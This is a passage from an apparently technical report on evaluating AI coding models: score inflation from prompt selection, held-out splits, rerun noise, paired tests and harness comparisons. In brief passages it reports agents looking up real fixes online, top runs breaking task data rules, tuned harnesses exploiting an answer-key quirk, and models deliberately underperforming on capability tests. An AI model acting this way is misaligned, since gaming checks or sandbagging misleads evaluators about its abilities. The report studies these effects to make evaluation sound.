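The unbiased score can be less accurate than the inflated one. With 20 equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.75, the top-scoring prompt's score on all 164 problems typically differs from its true accuracy by about 4 points, counting both inflation and chance, compared with about 6 points for a score from 49 fresh problems. But chance errors cancel out over many models and studies, while inflation always raises scores and grows with the number of prompts tried.

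The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator choosing among a few prompts on HumanEval might reasonably tune on 60 problems and report on 100, which lowers the standard error to 4 points.

### Keeping more problems for the reported score

An evaluator could choose a prompt on a different benchmark, such as MBPP, and then run it once on all 164 HumanEval problems, which gives a score with a standard error of 3.1 points. But the best prompt for MBPP's short descriptions may not suit HumanEval's docstrings, so the score could understate what tuning can achieve. Tuning on several benchmarks at once may reduce this risk. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a harness tuned jointly on tasks from five benchmarks, with five more kept out of the first stage of tuning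 to test whether the changes carry over.

Cross-validation uses every problem both to choose prompts and to score them. The evaluator divides HumanEval into five parts, or folds, of about 33 problems each, chooses the best prompt on four folds and scores it on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each fold has been held out once, so every problem counts once toward the score, with a prompt chosen without it. The standard error is again about 3 points.

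The evaluator has to choose the prompt again within each rotation. Picking the best prompt on all 164 problems and then averaging its scores over the five folds gives the same inflated score as before. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this happens because the model itself doesn't change, so a fixed prompt gives the same answers whichever fold a problem is in.

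With a fixed list of 20 prompts, cross-validation needs no extra runs, because the evaluator can run every prompt on every problem once and calculate the results for each split from those scores. Cross-validation is harder when a person writes new prompts after reading failures, because they will still remember the first four folds when they start the next rotation. An automatic optimiser can avoid this problem by starting from scratch for each rotation.

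The five rotations may choose five different prompts, so the final score measures the procedure for choosing a prompt rather than any one prompt. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the right approach, and that the score should estimate how well the prompt a tuning method returns will do, on average, on new problems. In their experiments with mathematics and law questions, the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. Part of that difference exists because the reference averages over several prompts instead of picking one.

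*Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) combines cross-validation with a test on other problems. For each model, it divides 342 recent LiveCodeBench problems into five folds and, in each rotation, uses a validation set to choose one of three candidate prompts. For each of four older releases, with 713 problems in total, it picks one of the five chosen prompts at random, so that results on the older problems cannot influence which prompt is tested on them.

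Larger benchmarks reduce both inflation and chance errors, but slowly. Xu and colleagues show that the number of problems has to grow with the square of the desired improvement, so halving either one takes four times as many problems. To bring the inflation from choosing among 20 equally good prompts down to 1 point, an evaluator would need about 5,600 problems if the prompts' errors are independent, or about 1,400 if the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

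### Repair settings need the same protection

A repair loop also requires choosing a round limit, a stopping rule and a repair prompt. Choosing these by their scores on the reported problems inflates the result, as it does for the task prompt. Five task prompts, four round limits and three repair prompts make 60 protocols. If their errors were independent, the best of 60 equally good protocols would score about 7.2 points too high on HumanEval. The real inflation would be much smaller, because protocols that differ in only one setting solve mostly the same problems.

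The type of feedback determines whether luck can inflate the score when someone chooses the number of debugging rounds after seeing the results. If the loop stops as soon as the hidden tests pass, extra rounds can never lower the score, and their only drawback is the extra compute. If the model relies on tests it wrote itself, the score can rise and fall between rounds. Someone who runs ten rounds and reports the best score has then picked from eleven, including the score before debugging, and the best may be partly due to luck.

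Published comparisons often give each method a different iteration limit. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a study of code generation, gives Reflexion up to ten iterations and MapCoder three plans with up to five iterations each. Readers need to know whether the researchers set these limits before or after seeing the scores.

Stopping rules can also fit the test problems too closely. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) sets the threshold for a compute-saving rule on the same 400 prompts that it uses to report how much accuracy the rule preserves, and it acknowledges that the result is therefore mildly optimistic. Adnan and Kuhn likewise took each model's restart point from its repair curve on HumanEval and then measured the benefit of restarting on the same benchmark. A cleaner test would fit the curve on some of the problems and try the restart on the rest.

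### METR's development and test sets

METR's 2024 guidelines apply the same separation to agents. The evaluator runs the agent on a development set, reads the failures, fixes their most important causes and runs the tasks again. The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain and every major type of failure has been dealt with. The evaluator can also stop after dealing with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. The agent attempts the test set only after this process ends.

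At that point, the evaluator may correct spurious failures and any other type of failure that they decided during development to always patch. A third party can then read the transcripts to check that every failed run has a written explanation and that the evaluator handled each type of failure as the procedure requires.

These corrections mostly raise the score, because the evaluator studies failures more closely than lucky successes. That suits METR, which wants to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. METR treats a significant drop in the score after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs as evidence of manipulation. But an evaluator comparing two protocols would have to correct both with equal care, or the one that got more attention would have an unfair advantage.

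The main warning sign of overfitting is a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two. When this happens, METR suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the extra tuning has lowered the test score. The gap is hard to interpret on a small benchmark because, with 119 HumanEval problems for tuning and 41 for testing, chance alone would typically make the two scores differ by about 7 points.

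METR lists other signs that a task may be faulty. An agent may do much better on the task than on others of similar difficulty, or its results may vary wildly between runs.

### Shared shortcuts and contamination

A held-out set can't reveal overfitting to a quirk that it shares with the tuning set. Ding and colleagues found an example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. The option with this statement was always the right answer. All three automatic tuning methods in the study produced harnesses that used this pattern.

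The test questions have the same quirk. With one tuned harness, a model of 0.8 billion parameters correctly answered all 53 test questions that had the option, but only 22 of the other 71. The score on held-out questions did rise, but most of the gain had nothing to do with mathematics. To catch this kind of shortcut, someone has to read the tuned prompt or harness, or test it on problems from another source.

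Contamination happens during training, when the model learns from the benchmark's problems, whereas overfitting a prompt leaves the model unchanged. Splitting HumanEval guards against overfitting, but the model may still have trained on the problems in every set. New private problems guard against contamination, but Xu and colleagues point out that selection inflates scores on private benchmarks too.

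Overfitting widens the elicitation gap because it raises the tuned protocol's score but not the baseline's. Contamination can raise both scores, so the gap may look smaller than it would on problems the model hasn't seen.

### What preregistration adds

A split works only if the evaluator chooses the prompt, models and metric before seeing results on the reporting problems. An evaluator disappointed by the score on the 41 reporting problems can adjust the prompt and try again, but after 20 such attempts the reporting set has become a second tuning set. The evaluator can also undermine the split by reporting only the models that improved, or by switching from pass@1 to pass@5 after seeing both.

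*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for preregistration, in which evaluators write down and date their plan before they collect results. Before preregistering, they set the goals, design the evaluation and plan the project. They may still change the preregistered plan, but they document and justify each change, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. The idea comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers also have strong incentives to publish favourable results.

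A useful plan for a study of prompts and repair would specify the split, the candidate prompts or the method for generating them, the repair settings, the budget, the scoring rule and the reasons for excluding a run. The number of candidates is especially important, because without it readers can't estimate how much choosing among them inflated the score. The international network similarly recommends recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded, and AISI has its researchers report both negative and positive results.

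In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, instructions tuned on 16 banking examples did worse than the originals. They then fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan and reran the experiment with new examples, and the loss did not replicate. Two methods that they expected to improve the selection of rewrites also failed to beat simply keeping whatever scored better. Without the plan, they could easily have left these results out and published only the clearest finding, that inflation shrinks as the selection set grows.

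Preregistration can't repair a poor design. A dated plan to tune and report on the same 164 problems would still give an inflated score.

### Should a ceiling estimate use every problem?

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do might object to holding problems back from prompt tuning. Tuning on more problems leads to better prompts, and a small reporting set gives an imprecise estimate. If some error is unavoidable, overestimating a dangerous ability seems safer than underestimating it.

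This objection is right if the claim is only that a model solved 141 of these 164 problems with some prompt. The best score on the full set is then the right number to report. But NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and the inflation matters when someone uses the score to predict performance on new problems.

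An inflated score can also support a claim that a model lacks an ability. Picking the best of 20 prompts favors lucky scores, so if the model still solves almost nothing with that prompt, the case for a real limitation is stronger.

Choosing the best-scoring prompt and reporting its score on the same problems inflates the result, but this inflation is a poor safety margin. Its size depends on how many prompts the evaluator tried and how many problems the benchmark has, not on what a skilled attacker might discover later. On HumanEval, choosing among 20 equally good prompts with independent errors would add 5.8 points on average, and choosing between two would add 1.8. An evaluator who wants a margin can add one to an unbiased score and explain its size.

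An evaluator can also tune on every problem without inflating the reported score. They first use cross-validation to estimate how well the tuning procedure works, then run the same procedure on all 164 problems and keep the resulting prompt. They report the cross-validated score as the estimate for that prompt. This estimate may be slightly low because each rotation used only four-fifths of the problems for tuning.

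## Comparing elicitation methods against repeated runs

Testing a chosen prompt on new problems removes the score inflation that comes from choosing it, but not the chance variation in a single run. The same model, protocol and problems can give a different score when run again, so a method that scores three points higher in one run may be no better than the other. The most direct way to judge a three-point difference is to rerun the test with nothing changed and see how much the score changes.

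### How far scores move in a rerun

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. It ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier.

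Small differences grow during an agent's work because everything the model writes becomes part of its next prompt. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. It wrote the same first 93 tokens both times, then planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put the method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

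An average can stay steady while individual results change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs in which GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks each time, but 32.7% of them at least once. A task "flips" if it passes in one run and fails in another. If a share f of N tasks flips between two identical runs, and the flips are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

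$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}$$

With 45 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, identical runs typically differ by about 5.4 points, or two to three tasks. With 445 tasks and a flip rate of 7%, they typically differ by 1.3 points.

Averaging several runs of each method reduces this noise. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ points, and one method is really δ points better. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

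$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The median σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed was 1.5 points. At that level, a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs of each method, a difference of 2 points takes 9, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

A team that uses an agent on a single task can't average over hundreds of tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested three agents, each with two models, on improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of the six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical variation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of the six average scores. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The seven highest scores overall came from runs that broke the task's rules about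 data, so reporting only the best run would have rewarded rule-breaking.

Reruns on the same tasks can't show how a result would change with other tasks. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on the same tasks from accuracy on other tasks, and recommends a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each question is. In tests with 22 AI models, this method estimated the uncertainty about new questions more precisely than simpler methods did.

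### Paired outcomes and McNemar's test

An evaluator who tests two methods on the same problems can compare the results problem by problem. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 problems with a plain prompt and 35 of the same 50 with a new prompt.

| | New prompt solves it | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt solves it | 28 | 2 |
| Plain prompt fails | 7 | 13 |

The 41 problems with the same result under both prompts don't favour either one. Of the other nine, the new prompt won seven and the plain prompt won two. McNemar's test treats these nine as coin tosses and calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. If b and c are the numbers of problems that only one of the two methods solves, the exact two-sided version is

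$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Nine coin tosses have 512 possible outcomes, and the plain prompt wins at most twice in 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 of them. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2 × 46/512, or about 0.18. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in almost one comparison in five, so the ten-point lead is weak evidence that the prompts differ.

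The same two scores can come with stronger or weaker evidence that the prompts differ. If the new prompt had solved five extra problems and lost none, p would be 0.06. If it had solved 15 extra and lost 10, p would be 0.42. Readers can't distinguish these cases if they see only "60% and 70%", so a report should also give the two counts, b and c.

Small benchmarks often produce too few disagreements, meaning tasks that one method solves and the other fails, to support a conclusion. If all the disagreements favour one method, five give p = 0.0625, so at least six are needed to pass the 5% level. Liu and Han, who compared coding harnesses in October 2026, calculated that a test with 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a 5-point difference four times in five. They cite a company that advertises a smaller gain, 2.4 points, for its own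 harness over Claude Code.

A low p-value from one pair of runs can still mislead. In the same study, the harnesses OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, both running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, differed by only one task out of 445 in the first run. In the second run, OpenCode solved 15 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.008). Liu and Han had compared three pairs of harnesses, which makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so they applied Holm's correction. This multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, and the result was still significant at p = 0.024. Over both runs combined, however, the difference was only 1.8 percentage points and no longer significant.

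### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han tested whether switching the harness changes a model's results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had expected to take a programmer more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted a larger set from the benchmark, with 445 scored tasks. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix in 71% of attempts.

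The table gives the number of hard tasks solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is a separate run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 19 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 23, 24 |
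| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |

No harness led consistently across the seven models. Each came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences was significant. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but in the second run each harness solved 24.

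At the median, a rerun and a harness swap each changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and a model swap changed 26%. A harness could still have a real advantage if most of the changes favored it, so Liu and Han also checked whether the same harness kept winning the same tasks. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one harness in a pair solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what chance would produce. Agents also edited nearly the same files after a harness swap as after a rerun.

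On the larger set, Liu and Han could put upper limits on the size of the differences. A non-significant result may only mean that a test had too few tasks, so showing that two harnesses perform alike requires a confidence interval that excludes any difference large enough to matter. The table gives each difference in points, with its 90% interval in brackets. The row for Claude Opus 5.5 covers the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.

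| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

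Eight of the twelve intervals lie entirely within 5 points of zero. Liu and Han first chose a limit of 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running this set, to match the smallest difference the set could reliably detect. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code is a full commercial product and mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

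The harness affected cost more clearly. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while OpenCode sends about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10%.

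### The two exceptions

The four wide intervals all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model. The largest deficits, 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably come from the cut-off replies. When Liu and Han left out every task on which either harness hit a limit or a technical fault, the deficits shrank to 3.4 and 4.6 points. This comparison may overstate the effect of the cut-offs, since the model may write its longest replies on tasks it would fail anyway. OpenCode also had a shorter time limit on the hard tasks, but raising it to Claude Code's limit removed all 12 timeouts and changed the number of solved tasks by only one.

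Liu and Han then modified OpenCode to prompt the model to continue, as Claude Code does, and tried it on 41 tasks that had failed in this way. The modified version succeeded in 63% of attempts, and the unmodified version, run again on the same tasks, succeeded in 59%, because most replies weren't cut off the second time. Any method tested only on earlier failures, as repair loops always are, will seem to work because some of those tasks would succeed on a rerun anyway.

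The other exception favours OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. Liu and Han don't identify a cause. The lead was under 2 points on the larger set, and the 14-point lead is probably inflated by chance, since it is the largest of the 21 single-model differences on the hard tasks. But the differences between OpenCode and the other harnesses varied more from model to model than chance would easily explain, so a harness comparison made with one model doesn't reliably predict the result with another.

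### Larger differences in other studies

Some studies report much bigger harness effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) compares two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks, with one run each. The harnesses differed by at most 2 points with one model and 8 points with the other, and the 95% interval for the 8-point difference is 0 to 18 points. Reruns of 50 tasks could easily produce differences this large. The comparison was also unequal because Goose and OpenHands-SDK had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. In four of the six combinations of model and harness, the paper's pass rate and its count of solved tasks disagree by one or two tasks, which is as large as some of the differences it measures.

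Vats and Golev's main result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of this gap may come from differences in token accounting, which they list as a possible cause. Goose's reported totals come to only 500 to 750 tokens per turn, too few to include the instructions and history that a model normally processes again at every turn.

Differences between harnesses on the Terminal-Bench leaderboards are too large to be chance. Vats and Golev cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, though the first used 65 times as many input tokens. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. Most of these scores have a margin of error between 1.6 and 2.9 points. Even if the margins are standard errors, the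 scores of nine equally good harnesses would typically span only about 7 points, rather than the 22 observed.

Differences in scores may also have causes other than the harness or chance. Companies submit these results themselves, and Guo and colleagues note that the entries may differ in prompts, versions and budgets. A company can also adjust its harness to the public tasks before it submits. The leaderboard shows how well a whole package can do on those tasks, but is weaker evidence of how it would do on others.

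*Harness-Bench* (2026) contains even wider gaps, in opposite directions for two models. Kimi-K3 scored 60.9 in Claude Code and 28.1 in Codex, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52.9 in Claude Code and 71.2 in Codex. Each score is an average over only 26 multimodal tasks. Kimi-K3's gap could come from a poor connection between the model and Codex as easily as from a weakness in Codex's design.

Two studies with repeated runs provide firmer evidence. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a harness with more features. Each average comes from ten runs whose scores varied by only a point or two, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of the tasks in R2E-Gym at least once in five attempts, so it could evidently solve most of them in that harness, but not reliably.

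The later version of the study by Zheng and colleagues averages three runs for each of seven general-purpose agents with three models. The scores with the minimal and full adapters are now 19.3% and 71.2%, close to the earlier single-run figures. The largest gap was 24.3 points, between Hermes Agent (62.8%) and GenericAgent (38.5%), both with Qwen 3.6-flash. Hermes Agent came first with every model, which no harness did in Liu and Han's study, though it beat OpenClaw by only 1.9 points each time. GenericAgent came last with every model, but it cost only a fifth to two-fifths as much as Hermes Agent.

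These results can be reconciled with those of Liu and Han because the three harnesses in their study are all mature tools for repairing software. The largest well-measured gaps elsewhere involve a harness that suited the model badly or used far fewer resources. The choice among good coding harnesses seems to matter little for most models, but a bad match can cut a score almost in half.

### The three-harness test in SWE-Bench Pro V2

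Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third harness called Pi.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

With GLM-5.3, Pi solved 21 tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved 15 that Pi failed (p = 0.41). Among the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only the 1.7-point difference between Pi and OpenCode was significant. Part of that difference arose because both harnesses gave the agent a different version of Node.js from the one the scoring system used, which crashed the scoring of five Kimi K3 attempts in Pi and two in OpenCode. Inkling's much lower score in Pi is a clear harness effect, but the other two models do not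 show it.

The researchers also calculated that the task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest, 65%, was variation specific to one task in one run. Because the test had one counted attempt per combination, this remainder mixes luck with any real tendency of a harness to suit particular tasks. The procedure also helps whichever harness runs out of time most often, because an attempt that failed after reaching the time limit got a second try in every combination.

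### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

A strong model might work around clumsy tools or a badly kept history that would cause a weaker one to fail. SWE-bench Verified scores collected in a survey by Guo and colleagues seem to fit this idea. The last column shows the share of the lower-scoring harness's failures that the other harness avoided.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points | Failures avoided |
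|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.4% (SWE-agent with tools) | 7.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.2% (the developer's own) | 2.0 | 8% |

Guo and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not controlled. The scores come from separate submissions whose model versions, reasoning settings and numbers of retries don't always match. The pair of harnesses compared also changes from row to row. The survey lists six harness results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only two for Gemini 3 Pro, and more results make a wide range more likely. The 2-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro could arise between two runs of the same setup.

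The same survey finds no such decline on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5's score ranges from 33.9% to 49.6% across harnesses, a spread of 15.7 points, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges from 59.4% to 80.2%, a spread of 20.8 points. Among the 20 models with at least three harness results, the median spread is 13.6 points.

Controlled tests give mixed evidence on whether the choice of harness matters less for stronger models. In the test by Dan and colleagues, the weakest model had by far the largest spread in points between harnesses. But its best harness avoided 47% of the failures in its worst one, compared with about 42% for the much stronger Kimi K3. Much of the apparent shrinkage in that test comes from scores close to 100%, which leave little room for a difference in points. In Liu and Han's study, the harnesses scored within about 2 points of one another on the larger set with both Claude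 Opus 5.5 and the cheaper DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The effect of a harness may also depend on how strong the model is. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied planning, tools and the handling of long histories in one small harness, with four models and 176 matched settings. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary, planning made weaker models more accurate and mainly reduced the cost of running stronger ones. The study ran each setting only once per task. A better test would run several generations of one developer's models repeatedly in the same harness versions, on tasks hard enough that the newest model still fails many.

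### One standard protocol or the best one for each model

Evaluators disagree about whether to test every model with the same protocol or each model with the protocol that suits it best. A standard protocol, like the one Vals AI uses, prevents improvements from a developer's harness from being mistaken for the model's own ability.

The main objection to a standard protocol is that it can favour one model over another. In the minimal harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview had been trained, the two models scored 34.9% and 34.4%. Each test used the same protocol for both models, but the gap between them was 32 points in the first and less than one point in the second. Liu and Han also cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost as much as 29 points in another.

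Equal limits can cause similar problems. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses Liu and Han tested scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure. Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. At that limit, the ranking mostly reflects how much each harness makes the model write. An agent told about the limit might also have worked differently.

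Testing each model in its developer's own harness avoids pairing it with a harness that suits it poorly, but the score then measures the model and harness together. In their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude models in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and the other models in mini-SWE-agent, and they describe the entries as "systems". Such scores are useful to a customer who will buy the combination, but they make models harder to compare, even within one family. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2% in Claude Code and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% in mini-SWE-agent, so some of the 6-point difference may come from the harness.

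Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl argue that a coding score always measures a whole system. They want leaderboards to require every entry to include the version of the harness, environment and dataset, plus at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. This would let readers see what they are comparing, whichever design the evaluator chose.

| Design | Question it answers |
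|---|---|
| The same protocol for every model | Which model does better under these conditions? |
| Each model in its developer's harness | Which product does better as sold? |
| The best of several protocols for each model, after equal tuning | Which model can do more with a given amount of elicitation? |
| Every model in every harness, with reruns | Does the effect of the harness depend on the model? |

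The third design comes closest to measuring an elicitation gap, but it is the hardest to run fairly. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on a favoured model and two on another, the favoured model has more chances to be tested with a protocol that suits it, and more chances of a high score by luck. The same problem arises when researchers spend months refining their own method and use the baseline unchanged. Liu and Han had to install OpenCode's search program in advance because OpenCode could not download it offline. Without that step, OpenCode's solve rate on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 11 points lower. The difference is only five tasks and could be chance, but a researcher with no stake in OpenCode might never have looked for the fault.

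Zheng and colleagues tuned only one of the harnesses they compared, GenericAgent, on the tasks used for the final score. They tuned it with Meta-Harness, a method that repeatedly rewrites a harness in response to test results. The rewritten version scored 2.8 to 6.6 points higher than the original, depending on the model. They say these gains are not evidence of superiority in a fair comparison.

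To equalise tuning effort, an evaluator can give each method or model the same number of candidate protocols, the same tuning problems and the same limits on tokens and working hours, then score the best protocol for each on held-out problems. Prompts that work well for one model rarely suit another, so a list of 20 written for one model still gives that model an advantage, even when every model has the same number of candidates. An automatic search that starts afresh for each model avoids this bias, but it may find improvements more easily for some models than for others.

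## What different capability claims need as evidence

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems. Someone might conclude that it can solve at least 60% of similar problems, that it is better than a model that solved 55, that customers can expect 60% of its answers to be right, or that it cannot solve the other 40 problems. These claims could be wrong for different reasons, so they need different safeguards.

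| Claim | Dangerous error | Essential safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do at least this | Too much help | Unseen problems, no help from the hidden tests, a check of how the model succeeded |
| Model A is better than model B | Either error, if it affects one model more | The same problems and scoring, equal budgets and tuning effort, paired results, reruns |
| The model performs like this in ordinary use | Either error, but too much help misleads a buyer more | Tasks, prompts, feedback and budget like the user's, several attempts per task |
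| The model can't do this | Too little elicitation | A competent search for better protocols, a matching budget, checks for deliberate failure, a margin for later methods |

### Minimum ability, comparisons and ordinary use

Poor elicitation can't make a claim about minimum ability false. If a better prompt would raise the score from 60% to 75%, "at least 60%" is still true. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to find the best protocol, but does need to check that the successes are genuine. METR recommends looking for specific evidence that a model has memorized a solution, such as long passages that match a published one. Another sign is a complete, working program written in one attempt for a task that should need repeated debugging.

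A claim about how well a model would do on similar problems also has to allow for chance. If the model solves 60 of 100 problems, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for its success rate is about 52%, so "at least 52%" is the safer claim.

In a comparison, an error that affects both models equally may leave the ranking unchanged. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring all models' answers in the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to learn what each model can do. It also warns that two companies may run the same model with different context limits or numerical precision. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies faults at the companies that run the models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. A new model can therefore lose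 a comparison because of a fault in the service that runs it.

For ordinary use, the average score may matter less than how the failures are distributed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a different 30% each time, because the user knows which tasks to give to someone else. The researchers found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only marginally, though they call the results preliminary. They also say that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does.

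### The premises of an inability claim

An evaluator who sees a model fail can conclude that it lacks an ability only if four premises hold:

1. The search for better protocols was competent.
2. The budget matched that of the people of concern.
3. The model wasn't underperforming on purpose.
4. Later methods won't change the result by more than a stated margin.

If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, all four hold only about 66% of the time.

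A conclusion that a model lacks a capability covers only the kind of task tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a practice task rules out a dangerous act only if the act requires success on that task. A model that fails a hacking exercise might still break into a system by a method the exercise doesn't cover. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, with review by outside experts, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate.

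### Was the search competent?

A long list of prompts and tools is weak evidence of a competent search, because they may all share the same fault. OpenClaw's 19.1% with the minimal adapter could have been mistaken for a real limitation if nobody had noticed that most of its patches were unusable.

METR suggests several ways to check for poor elicitation. The evaluator can run the whole procedure on a well-known reference model and see whether the score is about what others would expect. The new model also shouldn't be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. If the tasks vary in difficulty, success should be close to 100% on the easiest, where failures suggest poor elicitation, and fall towards zero on the hardest.

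The most convincing check is to have another team try to raise the score, since the first team can't easily see what it missed. If a second team with similar skills and a reasonable amount of time gains only a point or two, that is good evidence that the original score was close to the best the model can do.

### Did the budget match?

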